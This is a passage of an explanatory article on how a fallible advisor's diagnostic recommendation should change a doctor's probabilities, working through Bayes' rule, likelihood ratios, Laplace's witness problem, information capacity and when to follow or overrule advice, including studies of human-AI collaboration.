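# How a fallible advisor's recommendation should change the probabilities of competing diagnoses, and how people respond to one

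## What is the problem, and what does the doctor need to know?

A doctor who cannot tell which of several diseases a patient has will often take advice from a colleague, a laboratory or a computer program trained on past cases. Because any of these advisors can be wrong, a recommendation is only evidence about the disease, and the doctor has to work out how much it should change the probability she gave each disease before she heard it. Probability theory gives an exact answer once she can supply a few numbers. People who judge this unaided often give a different answer, and psychologists have measured the difference.

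Suppose a patient has four possible diagnoses, A, B, C and D. The doctor gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.25, C 0.10 and D 0.05, based on the history, the examination and what she knows of how common each disease is. These are her priors, the probabilities she holds before the recommendation. The advisor then names one diagnosis without giving a probability. Its accuracy is 80%, meaning that it names the true diagnosis 80% of the time, whichever diagnosis that is. The rest of the time it names one of the three false diagnoses, each equally often, so the probability that it names any particular false diagnosis is 0.20/3, or about 0.067.

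Suppose the advisor names B. The doctor thought A was more than twice as likely as B, but the advisor is usually right. She could switch to B, stay with A, or end up somewhere in between.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The patient either has B or does not, so the 0.25 describes the doctor's uncertainty. Philosophers call this a degree of belief, or credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* connects it to betting: someone whose degree of belief in a claim is 0.25 should find it acceptable to pay $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The doctor's four numbers must add up to 1 because the patient has exactly one of the four diseases.

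A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. The advisor's accuracy is an example. If the patient has B, the probability that the advisor names B, written P(names B | B), is 0.80. If the patient has A, the probability that it names B is P(names B | A) = 0.067. The doctor wants the reverse conditional probability, P(B | names B), which is the probability that the patient has B if the advisor names B. This is her posterior for B, the probability she should give B after hearing the recommendation.

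Bayes' rule gets her from one to the other. For each diagnosis, she multiplies the prior by the probability of the recommendation if that diagnosis is true. Then she divides the product for the diagnosis she cares about by the sum of all the products:

P(B | names B) = P(B) × P(names B | B) / P(names B)

For B the product is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. For A it is 0.60 × 0.067 = 0.04, and C and D together add 0.01. The sum, 0.25, is the probability that the advisor would name B. So the posterior for B is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, up from a prior of 0.25.

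The same calculation is often quicker in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so B starts at 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3. The advisor is 12 times as likely to name B if B is true as if any given rival is (0.80 against 0.067), and this multiple is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying 1/3 by 12 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.80. The method can also compare two diagnoses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the general rule that the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities after the evidence is their ratio before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio between them. Before the recommendation, A was ahead of B by 2.4 to 1. Afterwards, B is ahead of A by 12/2.4, or 5 to 1, and the doctor can work this out without considering C or D.

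### How often the advisor names B, and how often it is then right

The number 0.80 has now appeared twice with different meanings. The advisor names B for 80% of the patients who have B, and B is the true diagnosis for 80% of the patients for whom the advisor names B. The two figures are equal only because the prior for B happens to be one in four.

Suppose 3,000 patients all look like this one. B is the true diagnosis for 750 of them, and the advisor names B for 600 of those. It also wrongly names B for 150 of the other 2,250, so a recommendation of B is right 600 times out of 750, or 80% of the time. Only 150 patients have D, and the advisor names D for 120 of them, the same 80% it recognised with B. But it also names D for 190 of the 2,850 patients who don't have it, so a recommendation of D is right 120 times out of 310, or 39% of the time. The advisor recognises D as well as it recognises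 B, but D is so rare that mistakes about the many patients without it outnumber the correct calls. A doctor who hears "D" should raise her probability of D from 5% to 39%, nearly eight times what it was, but still think the patient probably has something else.

The two conditional probabilities can differ by much more than this. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on the theorem, about 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans that age died that year.

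For a test for a single disease, sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and positive predictive value is the proportion of people with a positive result who have the disease. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* reports that researchers generally treat sensitivity as stable for a given test, whereas the predictive value changes with the probability of disease before the test. Similarly, the advisor's maker can measure and publish an accuracy of 0.80, but can't publish one figure for the probability of a diagnosis after the advisor recommends it, because that probability depends on the patient.

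Even trained people confuse sensitivity with predictive value. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes work by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer in which clinicians, given the figures as conditional probabilities, often gave the sensitivity when asked for the predictive value. Only 10% answered correctly. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation* describes a related error, in which students and professionals leave out how common the disease is. Both errors tend to make a positive result look more conclusive than it is.

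An experiment with lay people suggests that much of the difficulty in interpreting a test result comes from having to reverse a conditional probability. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* (Brose, Binder and colleagues, 2023) reports that 109 participants watched videos of a physician explaining test results. In one version of a thyroid case, the physician said that 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer, that 20 of those 50 have a suspicious ultrasound, and that 110 of the 950 without cancer have one too. Participants had to work out how many of the patients with a suspicious ultrasound have cancer. The right answer is 20 out of 130, about 15%, but it is tempting to answer 20 out of 50. Across the study's four diseases, participants who heard the numbers in this form and saw no diagram were right 10% of the time. When the physician instead said that 130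 patients have a suspicious ultrasound and 20 of them have cancer, 72% were right, though they only had to repeat what they had just heard. A doctor who knows only her advisor's accuracy has information in the first form, so she still has to calculate how likely the diagnosis is given the advisor's recommendation.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Bayes' rule needs a prior for each diagnosis and the probability of the recommendation under each diagnosis. The example gets by with a single number for the advisor, the 0.80, because it makes several assumptions about the patient and the advisor:

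- The list of diagnoses is complete, and only one of them is true. If the patient might have some fifth disease, the doctor has in effect given it a prior of zero, and no recommendation can raise a zero.
- The doctor knows the accuracy. She has a figure from enough past cases, similar enough to this one, to use 0.80 without hedging.
- The accuracy is the same for every diagnosis. An overall success rate does not guarantee this. A program that named A for everybody would be right for 60% of patients like this one, and its recommendation would tell the doctor nothing.
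- The advisor spreads its errors evenly. When B is the truth and the advisor misses it, it is as likely to name D as A.
- The recommendation is conditionally independent of the evidence behind the prior. Once we fix the true diagnosis, knowing what the doctor saw tells us nothing more about what the advisor will say. Suppose her 0.60 for A rests partly on an X-ray. Among patients who really have B, the advisor must then name B 80% of the time both when the X-ray looks like A and when it does not. That is hard to believe of an advisor that read the same X-ray.

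Each of these can fail, some of them easily, and the failures change the answer in different ways.

The model of the advisor comes from outside medicine. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, use it for people paid small sums to label images, whose answers a researcher then has to combine. They start with a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true label, the probability that the worker chooses each label. With four labels, the table has 12 numbers to estimate. If accuracy can differ between labels but errors are spread evenly, there are only four. The doctor's case also assumes the same accuracy for every label, which leaves one number to estimate.

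Li and Yu remark that the full table is flexible but often overfits when data are scarce, meaning that it picks up accidents of the sample. A doctor with a few dozen past cases may well be better off with one number that is roughly right than with 12 that are mostly noise. (With only two diagnoses, the assumption about errors comes for free, because there is only one wrong answer to give.)

### Why Bayes' rule is the standard

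Philosophers have given two main kinds of reason, one about betting and one about accuracy, why the doctor should follow this rule and not, say, go halfway between her own view and the advisor's.

The betting argument is usually called the Dutch book argument, after a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. In the encyclopedia's example, someone gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its negation a probability of 0.30. He will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. He spends $105 and exactly one ticket pays, so he loses $5 either way. This argument supports keeping one's probabilities consistent at a single time. David Lewis and Paul Teller extended it to changes of belief, and their version can be applied to the doctor.

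Suppose the doctor plans to raise her probability for B only to 0.60 if the advisor names it. Before hearing the advice, she should regard two bets as fair. The first costs $80, pays $100 if the advisor names B and B is true, and refunds the $80 if the advisor names anything else. The second costs $5 and pays $20 if the advisor names B, which she expects with probability 0.25. If the advisor does name B, her new probability of 0.60 makes her willing to sell, for $60, a ticket that pays $100 if B is true. If B is true, the $100 she wins on the first bet goes to the ticket's buyer. She has paid $85 for the two bets and received $20 from the second bet and $60 for the ticket, so she loses $5 whether or not B is true. If the advisor names anything else, she gets her $80 back and loses the $5 she paid for the second bet. Someone who knew her plan could therefore arrange in advance for her to lose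 $5 in every case. If she planned to move to 0.80 instead, no such set of bets would exist.

Not everyone finds this convincing. A doctor who hates gambling might reasonably refuse all of these bets, and refusing wouldn't make her beliefs any worse. The risk of losing money also seems the wrong kind of reason for believing something about a patient.

The accuracy argument replaces money with a penalty for inaccuracy, the squared distance between a degree of belief and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. By the doctor's own prior, B is true in 80% of the cases in which the advisor names it. If she plans to believe B to degree x in those cases, her expected penalty is 0.80(1 − x)² + 0.20x². This is lowest at x = 0.80, where it is 0.16. It is 0.20 at x = 0.60 and about 0.18 at x = 0.95. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved the general result in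 2006 for every "strictly proper" scoring rule. A rule is strictly proper if any set of probabilities has a lower expected penalty, calculated from those same probabilities, than any alternative has.

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, question why the doctor's prior, which supplies the weights in the expected penalty, should settle what she believes later. Their own argument doesn't use expectations. They add the penalties of a prior and an updating plan, and prove that if the plan departs from Bayes' rule, some other pair of prior and plan has a lower total penalty however the world turns out. This result is stronger because it makes a bad plan inconsistent, not merely worse in expectation, though it still needs assumptions about how to measure inaccuracy.

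The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out further conditions. The standard results assume that the evidence is a true proposition, learned with certainty, from a list of possibilities known in advance. The doctor's situation fits this about as well as any real one could, because she knows she will hear one of four names, and then she hears it. The expected-accuracy argument also assumes that she weighs possible penalties by their probability alone. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that a particular kind of risk-averse reasoner should plan to update by a different rule. This assumption seems reasonable to dispute in decision theory, but disputing it does little to justify simply going halfway.

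Both arguments constrain how the doctor's probabilities fit together, but she would satisfy them equally well if she had started with D at 0.60. Neither explains where 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 should come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology calls this the problem of the priors, and Bayesians disagree about it. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians require more, typically that a person with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them equal probability. For four diagnoses that means 0.25 each, and the advisor's recommendation would then raise whichever one it named to 0.80. But the equal probabilities depend on how the diagnoses are listed. If A is split into two subtypes, there are five diagnoses at 0.20 each, so B becomes less probable although nobody has learned anything about B.

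A doctor can start from how common each disease is among patients like hers, rather than treating them as equally likely, but her estimates can be badly wrong. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the estimates of 414 family physicians for a set of written cases. Before any test result, their median probability for breast cancer was 10%, where the evidence supported 0.2%. For cervical and colorectal cancer the median was 5%, against 0.01% and 0.06%. Under Bayes' rule, an error in the prior carries through to the posterior. Evidence as strong as the advisor's recommendation, with a likelihood ratio of 12, raises a prior of 10% to 57%, and a prior of 0.2% to a little over 2%.

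## What probability should each diagnosis have after the recommendation?

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved a version of the doctor's problem with a witness in place of the advisor. Someone draws one number from an urn that holds a thousand, and a witness announces that it was number 79. Experience has shown that this witness deceives one time in ten. Laplace asks how probable it is that number 79 was drawn.

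Before the announcement, the probability that number 79 had come out was 1/1000. Laplace compares the two ways the announcement could have come about. In the first, 79 came out and the witness told the truth, which has probability 1/1000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000. In the second, another number came out (probability 999/1000), the witness lied (1/10), and the lie happened to be 79. Laplace supposes that the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, so the chance of picking 79 from the 999 numbers still in the urn is 1/999. Multiplying these three probabilities gives 1/10,000.

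So the announcement is nine times as likely to be true as false, and the probability that number 79 came out is 9/10. This is exactly the witness's veracity. Some other number was 999 times as likely to come out as 79, but a liar would choose 79 only once in 999 lies, and the two 999s cancel. (They would not cancel if the witness had bet on 79, as Laplace goes on to show.)

A witness can also be honest and mistaken. Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his technical treatise on probability (third edition, 1820), allows for both faults. Suppose the witness is honest with probability h and sees the number correctly with probability s, and the urn holds K numbers. The probability that the announced number came out is then

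hs + (1 − h)(1 − s)/(K − 1)

The witness's accuracy is the sum of the two terms. The first covers a witness who sees correctly and reports honestly. The second covers one who misreads the number, lies about what he thinks he saw, and happens to name the right number. If a laboratory machine identifies one of four diseases correctly nine times in ten, and a clerk copies its result correctly nine times in ten, the accuracy of the result the doctor receives is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. She doesn't have to know whether the machine or the clerk made a particular mistake, as long as the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong diseases.

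### The formula for any prior

The doctor's four diagnoses start with unequal probabilities, unlike Laplace's thousand numbers, so she needs a formula that works for any prior. Let p be the prior of the diagnosis the advisor names, a the advisor's accuracy, and K the number of diagnoses.

If the named diagnosis is true, the advisor names it with probability a, so the probability that it is true and the advisor names it is ap. If a rival is true, the advisor names this diagnosis by mistake with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1), whichever rival it is, and the rivals have a combined prior of 1 − p. The probability of a mistaken recommendation of this diagnosis is therefore (1 − a)(1 − p)/(K − 1). The posterior is the share of correct recommendations in the total:

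posterior = ap / [ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

This formula uses only the prior of the named diagnosis, p. The answer is the same however the doctor divides the remaining 1 − p among the rivals.

Dividing the probability of a correct recommendation by the probability of a mistaken one gives the odds, and the formula becomes a multiplication:

posterior odds = L × prior odds, where L = a(K − 1)/(1 − a)

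L is the likelihood ratio. With an accuracy of 0.80 and four diagnoses, it is 0.80 × 3/0.20, or 12, whichever diagnosis the advisor names. A starts at odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5, and a recommendation of A raises them to 18, a probability of 0.95. C starts at odds of 1 to 9, and a recommendation of C raises them to 12 to 9, a probability of 0.57. The table gives the doctor's probabilities after each of the four possible recommendations.

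| Diagnosis | Prior | Advisor names A | Advisor names B | Advisor names C | Advisor names D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | **0.95** | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.033 | **0.80** | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.027 | **0.57** | 0.065 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.024 | **0.39** |
| Probability of hearing this | | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Diagnosis A should have a probability of 0.95 when the advisor names it, but D should have a probability of only 0.39 when the same advisor names it. The advisor's accuracy of 0.80 is the average of the four figures in bold, weighted by how often it will name each diagnosis. That average describes the advisor well over many patients like this one, but it is a poor guide to most single recommendations.

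When the advisor names D, A and D become equally probable. A was 12 times as probable as D beforehand, and the recommendation multiplies the odds of D relative to A by 12.

The posteriors in each row of the table average to that diagnosis's prior when they are weighted by the probabilities in the bottom row. For B, the average of the four posteriors is 0.25. The average must equal the prior, because if the doctor could tell in advance that the advice would on average make B more probable, she should already have raised her probability for B. The recommendation will usually lower B's probability a good deal, but one time in four it will raise it to 0.80.

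### Multiplying odds

Researchers who study people's use of AI take the odds form as their standard of rational belief. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, describes a rational Bayesian as someone who multiplies prior odds by the likelihood ratio, and notes that the order of the evidence then doesn't affect the result. Suppose the doctor hears the recommendation of B before she knows anything about the patient, when each diagnosis has a probability of 0.25. B rises to 0.80 and the others fall to 0.067 each. She then takes the history and examines the patient, and this evidence favours the four diagnoses in the ratio 60 : 25 : 10 : 5. Multiplying 0.80 by 25 for B, and 0.067 by 60, 10 and 5 for the others, gives B 20 parts out of 25, or 0.80 again. She would have reached the same probabilities if she had examined the patient first, provided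 that the recommendation and her own evidence are independent given the diagnosis.

L is also a better guide than accuracy to how strong a recommendation is, because a small increase in accuracy can raise L a lot. Increasing an advisor's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves its error rate and raises L from 12 to 27. A recommendation of D would then raise the probability of D to 0.59 instead of 0.39. At an accuracy of 0.99, L is 297.

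Li and Yu derived the same quantity while studying how to combine many workers' answers. In their model, when no label is favoured in advance, the best rule is a vote weighted by the logarithm of each worker's L. Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying the likelihood ratios. With four labels, a worker of accuracy 0.80 has an L of 12 and a worker of accuracy 0.50 has an L of 3. If two of the weaker workers agree against the stronger one, their combined factor is 9, which is less than 12, so the stronger worker's answer should win. A simple majority vote would wrongly choose the pair's answer. Three weaker workers who agree have a combined factor of 27, which is enough to outvote the stronger one. The rule assumes that workers make mistakes independently.

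### What happens to the diagnoses the advisor did not name

When the advisor names B, the probability of A falls from 0.60 to 0.16, that of C from 0.10 to 0.027, and that of D from 0.05 to 0.013. A's probability falls far more than the others do in absolute terms, but all three fall to 27% of their earlier values.

If a rival of B is the true diagnosis, the advisor recommends B with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1), or 0.067 here. The overall probability of the recommendation is 0.25, so by Bayes' rule each rival's prior is multiplied by 0.067/0.25 = 0.27. This factor is the same for every rival, so the ratios between rivals don't change. A was six times as probable as C before the recommendation and still is.

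The doctor can therefore fill in the whole table quickly by working out the posterior of the named diagnosis, 0.80, and dividing the remaining 0.20 among the others in proportion to their old probabilities. When the advisor's errors are evenly spread, a recommendation of B lowers the probabilities of A, C and D by the same proportion. A doctor who favoured A might mistakenly treat it as evidence against A in particular, because A was the obvious answer. The recommendation doesn't help her decide between A and C if B turns out to be wrong.

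### When the posterior equals the accuracy

Laplace's witness was right nine times in ten, and the posterior was 9/10. The doctor's advisor is right 80% of the time, and its recommendation of B has a posterior of 0.80. Both results have the same cause. A diagnosis with a prior of 1/K has prior odds of 1 to K − 1. Multiplying by L gives

a(K − 1)/(1 − a) × 1/(K − 1) = a/(1 − a)

and these are the odds of something with probability a. In Laplace's urn L is 0.9 × 999/0.1, or 8,991, and the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1. The witness's word is enormously strong evidence, and it needs to be, because the event was so improbable.

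If the named diagnosis has a prior of 1/K, where K is the number of diagnoses, its posterior equals the advisor's accuracy, even if the other diagnoses are not equally probable. This is true of B, whose prior is 1/4 among four diagnoses, although A is twelve times as probable as D. The posterior is higher than the advisor's accuracy if the prior is above 1/K, and lower if it is below. It is therefore 0.95 if the advisor names A, 0.57 for C, and 0.39 for D.

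A doctor who uses the advisor's accuracy as the posterior probability is in effect replacing their own priors with equal ones. This happens to do no harm for B, but for D it gives twice the correct probability.

### Advice no better than guessing, and advice that is worse

An advisor who picks one of K diagnoses at random, ignoring the patient, is right with probability 1/K. When a is 1/K, the numerator and denominator of L are both (K − 1)/K, so L is 1 and the odds don't change, as they shouldn't for a random recommendation. The recommendation raises the probability of the named diagnosis if a is above 1/K, where L is greater than 1, and lowers it if a is below 1/K, where L is less than 1.

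The old treatise *On Probability* shows that, with two possibilities, a witness who asserts that an event happened makes it more probable only if his veracity is greater than 1/2. This rule does not hold for longer lists, as Laplace's example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* shows. If an urn holds two numbers and a witness whose veracity is 4/10 announces number 1, its probability falls from 1/2 to 4/10. If the urn holds three numbers, any veracity above 1/3 raises the probability, so the same witness takes number 1 from 1/3 to 4/10.

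The doctor has four diagnoses, so her dividing line is 0.25. An advisor with an accuracy of 0.40 would be wrong more often than right, but its recommendation of B would still have an L of 2 and raise B from 0.25 to 0.40. An advisor with an accuracy of 0.10 would lower B to 0.10 by naming it. If an advisor were never right, the doctor could rule out whatever it named. If it named B, she would be left with A at 0.80, C at 0.13 and D at 0.07, and would be more confident in A than before.

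The last result depends on her knowing that the advisor is always wrong. In practice, an advisor that has done worse than chance has more likely had bad luck or had its labels switched, and someone should find out which before treating its recommendation as evidence against the diagnosis it names.

### Why a longer list makes a recommendation stronger

L contains the factor K − 1, so with the accuracy and the prior held fixed, a recommendation is stronger evidence when the advisor chooses from more diagnoses. This surprises many people, because a longer list seems to offer more ways to go wrong. In the following example, the diagnosis has a prior of 0.05, the advisor has an accuracy of 0.80, and only the length of the list changes.

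| Number of diagnoses | Chance of naming this one when a given rival is true | L | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 12 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 76 | 0.80 |

Out of 1,000 patients, 50 have the diagnosis. However long the list of possible diagnoses is, the advisor correctly diagnoses 40 of them and misdiagnoses 190 of the other 950. With only two diagnoses on the list, all 190 mistakes must name this one, and they far outnumber the 40 correct recommendations. With four, the mistakes are spread evenly over three wrong names, so about 63 name this one. With twenty, only 10 do, so a recommendation of this diagnosis is right 40 times out of 50.

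The number of mistakes is the same in all three cases, but the number that produce this particular recommendation differs. Similarly, two people who independently name the same four-digit code are more likely to know something than two people who agree about the result of a coin toss, because they are much less likely to match by accident.

This result assumes that the advisor's accuracy stays fixed as the number of diagnoses grows. Being right 80% of the time is harder with twenty diagnoses than with two, since guessing would be right 5% of the time with twenty and 50% with two. If a developer adds 16 diseases to the advisor's list, its accuracy will probably fall, so the doctor can't assume that L will rise from 12 to 76. If accuracy fell to about 39% at K = 20, L would still be 12.

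The other is how to count K, which should be the number of names over which the advisor's mistakes are evenly spread. Suppose the doctor splits A into two subtypes on her own list, while the advisor still only distinguishes A, B, C and D. When the patient has either subtype of A, the advisor still names B with probability 0.067, so L should stay at 12 and a recommendation of B should still take B to 0.80. Putting K = 5 into the formula would wrongly raise L to 16 and the posterior to 0.84. The same rule applies to Laplace's other urn, with one white ball and 999 black ones. A witness who reports only the colour has only one possible false report, no matter how many balls there are.

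### How much information a recommendation carries

The effect of K suggests that accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much an advisor tells the doctor. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines, measures this in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely diagnoses takes two such questions, so a perfect advisor would supply two bits.

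In this theory, the fallible advisor corresponds exactly to the K-ary symmetric channel. *A Fresh Look at Coding for q-ary Symmetric Channels* (2009) defines it (with q for K) as a channel that outputs the input symbol with probability 1 − ε and each of the other symbols with probability ε/(q − 1). For the doctor, the disease is the input, the recommendation is the output, and ε is 0.20. According to *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement*, Good and Card introduced the idea of patient and doctor as a communication channel in 1971.

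Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) shows how to calculate the capacity of such a channel, which is the most information it can deliver on average per symbol. When every input has the same set of error probabilities, and so does every output, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs minus the uncertainty that the errors create. For the advisor this becomes

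capacity = log₂ K + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(K − 1)]

With K = 4 and a = 0.80, the three terms are 2, −0.26 and −0.78, which sum to 0.96 bits. An advisor who is wrong one time in five gives the doctor less than half of the two bits that a perfect advisor would give, because she doesn't know which recommendations are wrong.

At the same accuracy, the capacity is 0.28 bits for two diagnoses and 2.75 bits for twenty. *A Fresh Look at Coding for q-ary Symmetric Channels* also gives the limit for very long lists, where the capacity as a share of log₂ K approaches 1 − ε. A channel that loses symbols at the same rate has this capacity if the receiver knows which ones are missing. So with enough alternatives, an undetected mistake loses proportionally little more information than a missing answer. Laplace's witness, with a veracity of 90%, is fairly close to this limit, since he supplies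 8.5 of the 9.97 bits (85%) needed to identify one number in a thousand.

Engineers use the same formula to rate brain–computer interfaces, which let a person select a letter or command with brain signals. *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test* lists the formula's assumptions: the user is equally likely to want each option, the accuracy is always the same, and each wrong option is equally likely to be selected. The doctor makes the same assumptions about her advisor, except that she doesn't assume equal priors.

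*Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface* applies the formula to four options. Capacity is zero at 25% accuracy and rises again when the advice is worse than guessing, reaching 0.42 bits for an interface that is never right, because each wrong selection rules out one option. The researchers counted capacity as zero for any accuracy at or below 25%. This is sensible for comparing devices, because a user whose device keeps selecting the wrong letter gets little benefit from the information, even though it is there in principle.

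The advisor provides at most 0.96 bits on average, and only when all four diagnoses are equally probable beforehand. The doctor already leans towards A, so she can expect to learn less. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* calculates the information in each possible test result from how it changes the probabilities, then averages these amounts, weighted by how likely each result is. In its example, three possible results provide 0.23, 0.34 and 0.63 bits, and the weighted average is 0.345 bits. For the doctor's advisor, the same method gives 0.47 bits for a recommendation of A, 0.96 for B, 0.98 for C and 0.76 for D, with a weighted average of 0.69 bits.

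A recommendation of A gives her the least information because she half expected it, yet it leaves her the most certain, with a probability of 0.95 for one diagnosis. A recommendation of D gives her the most information and leaves her the least certain. Her uncertainty before any advice is 1.49 bits, and on average the advisor reduces it to 0.80. But if the advisor names D, it rises to 1.74 bits, because she started with a clear favourite and now has two diagnoses at 0.39 each.

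## When should the recommendation change the decision?

After the advisor recommends D, the doctor gives A and D the same probability, 0.39, and she still has to decide what to do. Every recommendation from this advisor changes her probabilities, but she has only a few options for the patient, so her decision often stays the same. When the advisor recommends A, for example, she becomes surer of A and makes the diagnosis she would have made anyway.

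### When to switch

Suppose the doctor must settle on one diagnosis, and every wrong diagnosis is equally bad. She is then right most often if she picks the most probable one. Before the recommendation that is A. If the advisor names another diagnosis, A stays ahead of the ones it leaves out, so she only has to compare A with the one it named. The recommendation multiplies the ratio of the named diagnosis to A by L. She should therefore switch when

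L > prior of the favourite / prior of the named diagnosis

The ratio on the right is 0.60/0.25 = 2.4 for B, 6 for C and 12 for D. An advisor with an accuracy of 0.80 has an L of 12, so the doctor should switch to B or C if the advisor names either one. If it names D, L equals the ratio, so D and her original diagnosis are equally probable and she has no reason to prefer either.

The rule also gives the accuracy that an advisor needs. If the favourite's prior is r times that of the named diagnosis, L exceeds r when the accuracy is above r/(r + K − 1). For the doctor's four diagnoses, that is 0.44 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.80 for D. An advisor with an accuracy between 0.25 and 0.44 is better than guessing, and its recommendations should move her probabilities, but none of them should change her diagnosis. If its accuracy is 0.40 and it names B, for instance, A falls to 0.48 but is still ahead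 of B at 0.40. (An advisor that is right less than about 12% of the time becomes useful again, because its naming A is then a good enough reason to switch to B.)

### Following, ignoring and combining

The advisor's accuracy of 0.70 gives an L of 7. This is more than the 6 needed for C but less than the 12 needed for D, so the doctor should accept a recommendation of A, B or C but stay with A if the advisor recommends D. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones. Each entry is the probability that the advisor makes that recommendation and the doctor's diagnosis is then right.

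| Policy | Names A | Names B | Names C | Names D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the advisor, always choose A | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Always follow the advisor | 0.42 | 0.175 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Follow A, B and C, overrule D | 0.42 | 0.175 | 0.07 | 0.06 | **0.725** |

The doctor who combines the two sources is right 72.5% of the time, compared with 70% for the advisor alone and 60% for the doctor alone. The 2.5-point gain over the advisor comes entirely from patients for whom the advisor names D. Out of 1,000 patients overall, 60 in that group have A and only 35 have D.

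How much she gains by combining depends on how good the advisor is.

| Accuracy | L | Switch from A if the advisor names | Ignore | Always follow | Combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 | nothing | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 3 | B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 0.60 | 4.5 | B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 7 | B or C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| 0.80 | 12 | B or C (D is a tie) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
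| 0.90 | 27 | B, C or D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Combining her own judgment with the advisor's recommendation beats relying on either alone only when the advisor's accuracy is between 0.44 and 0.80. Below that range she should ignore the advisor, and above it she should always follow the recommendation. The advantage of combining is largest at 0.60, where she and the advisor are equally accurate.

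*Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) finds the same three regions in a model where a decision maker and an AI each receive an independent signal about which of two states is true. If one signal is much more accurate than the other, the decision maker should use only that one. If the signals are close in accuracy, he should follow them when they agree and choose the state with the higher prior when they don't. With a prior of 0.60 and two signals that are each right 80% of the time, this last rule makes him right 83.2% of the time.

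They also show what happens if being wrong alone is one and a half times as bad for him as being wrong together with the AI, perhaps because he would take all the blame. In the same example, he then follows the AI in every case once its accuracy passes 80%. His own accuracy drops from 83.2% to 80%, so a slightly better AI has led to worse decisions. A doctor who worries about having to justify overruling the software could have the same problem.

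In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give a condition that researchers can check without knowing how anyone reached a decision. They consider yes-or-no questions and assume that when the human and the AI agree, the final decision follows their shared view. The combination is then more accurate than either party alone if and only if the human is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI, and the AI is right in more than half of the cases where the human gives way.

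In three of seven clinical studies, five of which used a simulated AI, the human and AI together did better than either alone. In one of the other four, 12 radiologists read knee scans, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. When they kept their own reading against the AI's, they were right in 202 of 440 cases (46%). Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 76% on their own and 80% for the AI. In a study of colorectal lesions, 21 endoscopists were right 79% of the time when they overruled the AI, and the AI was right about 60% of the time when they switched to its answer. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for their first judgments and 73% for the AI. The studies were not designed to test this, but they show that a human can fail to improve on a good AI by overruling it in the wrong cases.

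The doctor can tell which recommendations to overrule because she knows how the advisor's mistakes are distributed and that, for any given diagnosis, they are independent of her own evidence. Without this knowledge, no way of combining opinions is safe. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider several agents who each give a probability for a yes-or-no question. Each agent is calibrated, so the things it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into an answer will in some situations be less accurate than the worst agent, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. The rule can safely follow a different agent only when that agent is completely certain, since a calibrated agent is never certain and wrong. A 95% prediction isn't safe to follow in the same way, because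 it may be much less reliable when another agent disagrees.

### When some mistakes are worse than others

Missing a dangerous disease is usually worse than missing a mild one. If the harm depends only on which disease she misses, the doctor should weight each diagnosis's probability by the cost of missing it and choose the largest product. The switching rule becomes

L > (prior of the favourite × cost of missing it) / (prior of the named diagnosis × cost of missing it)

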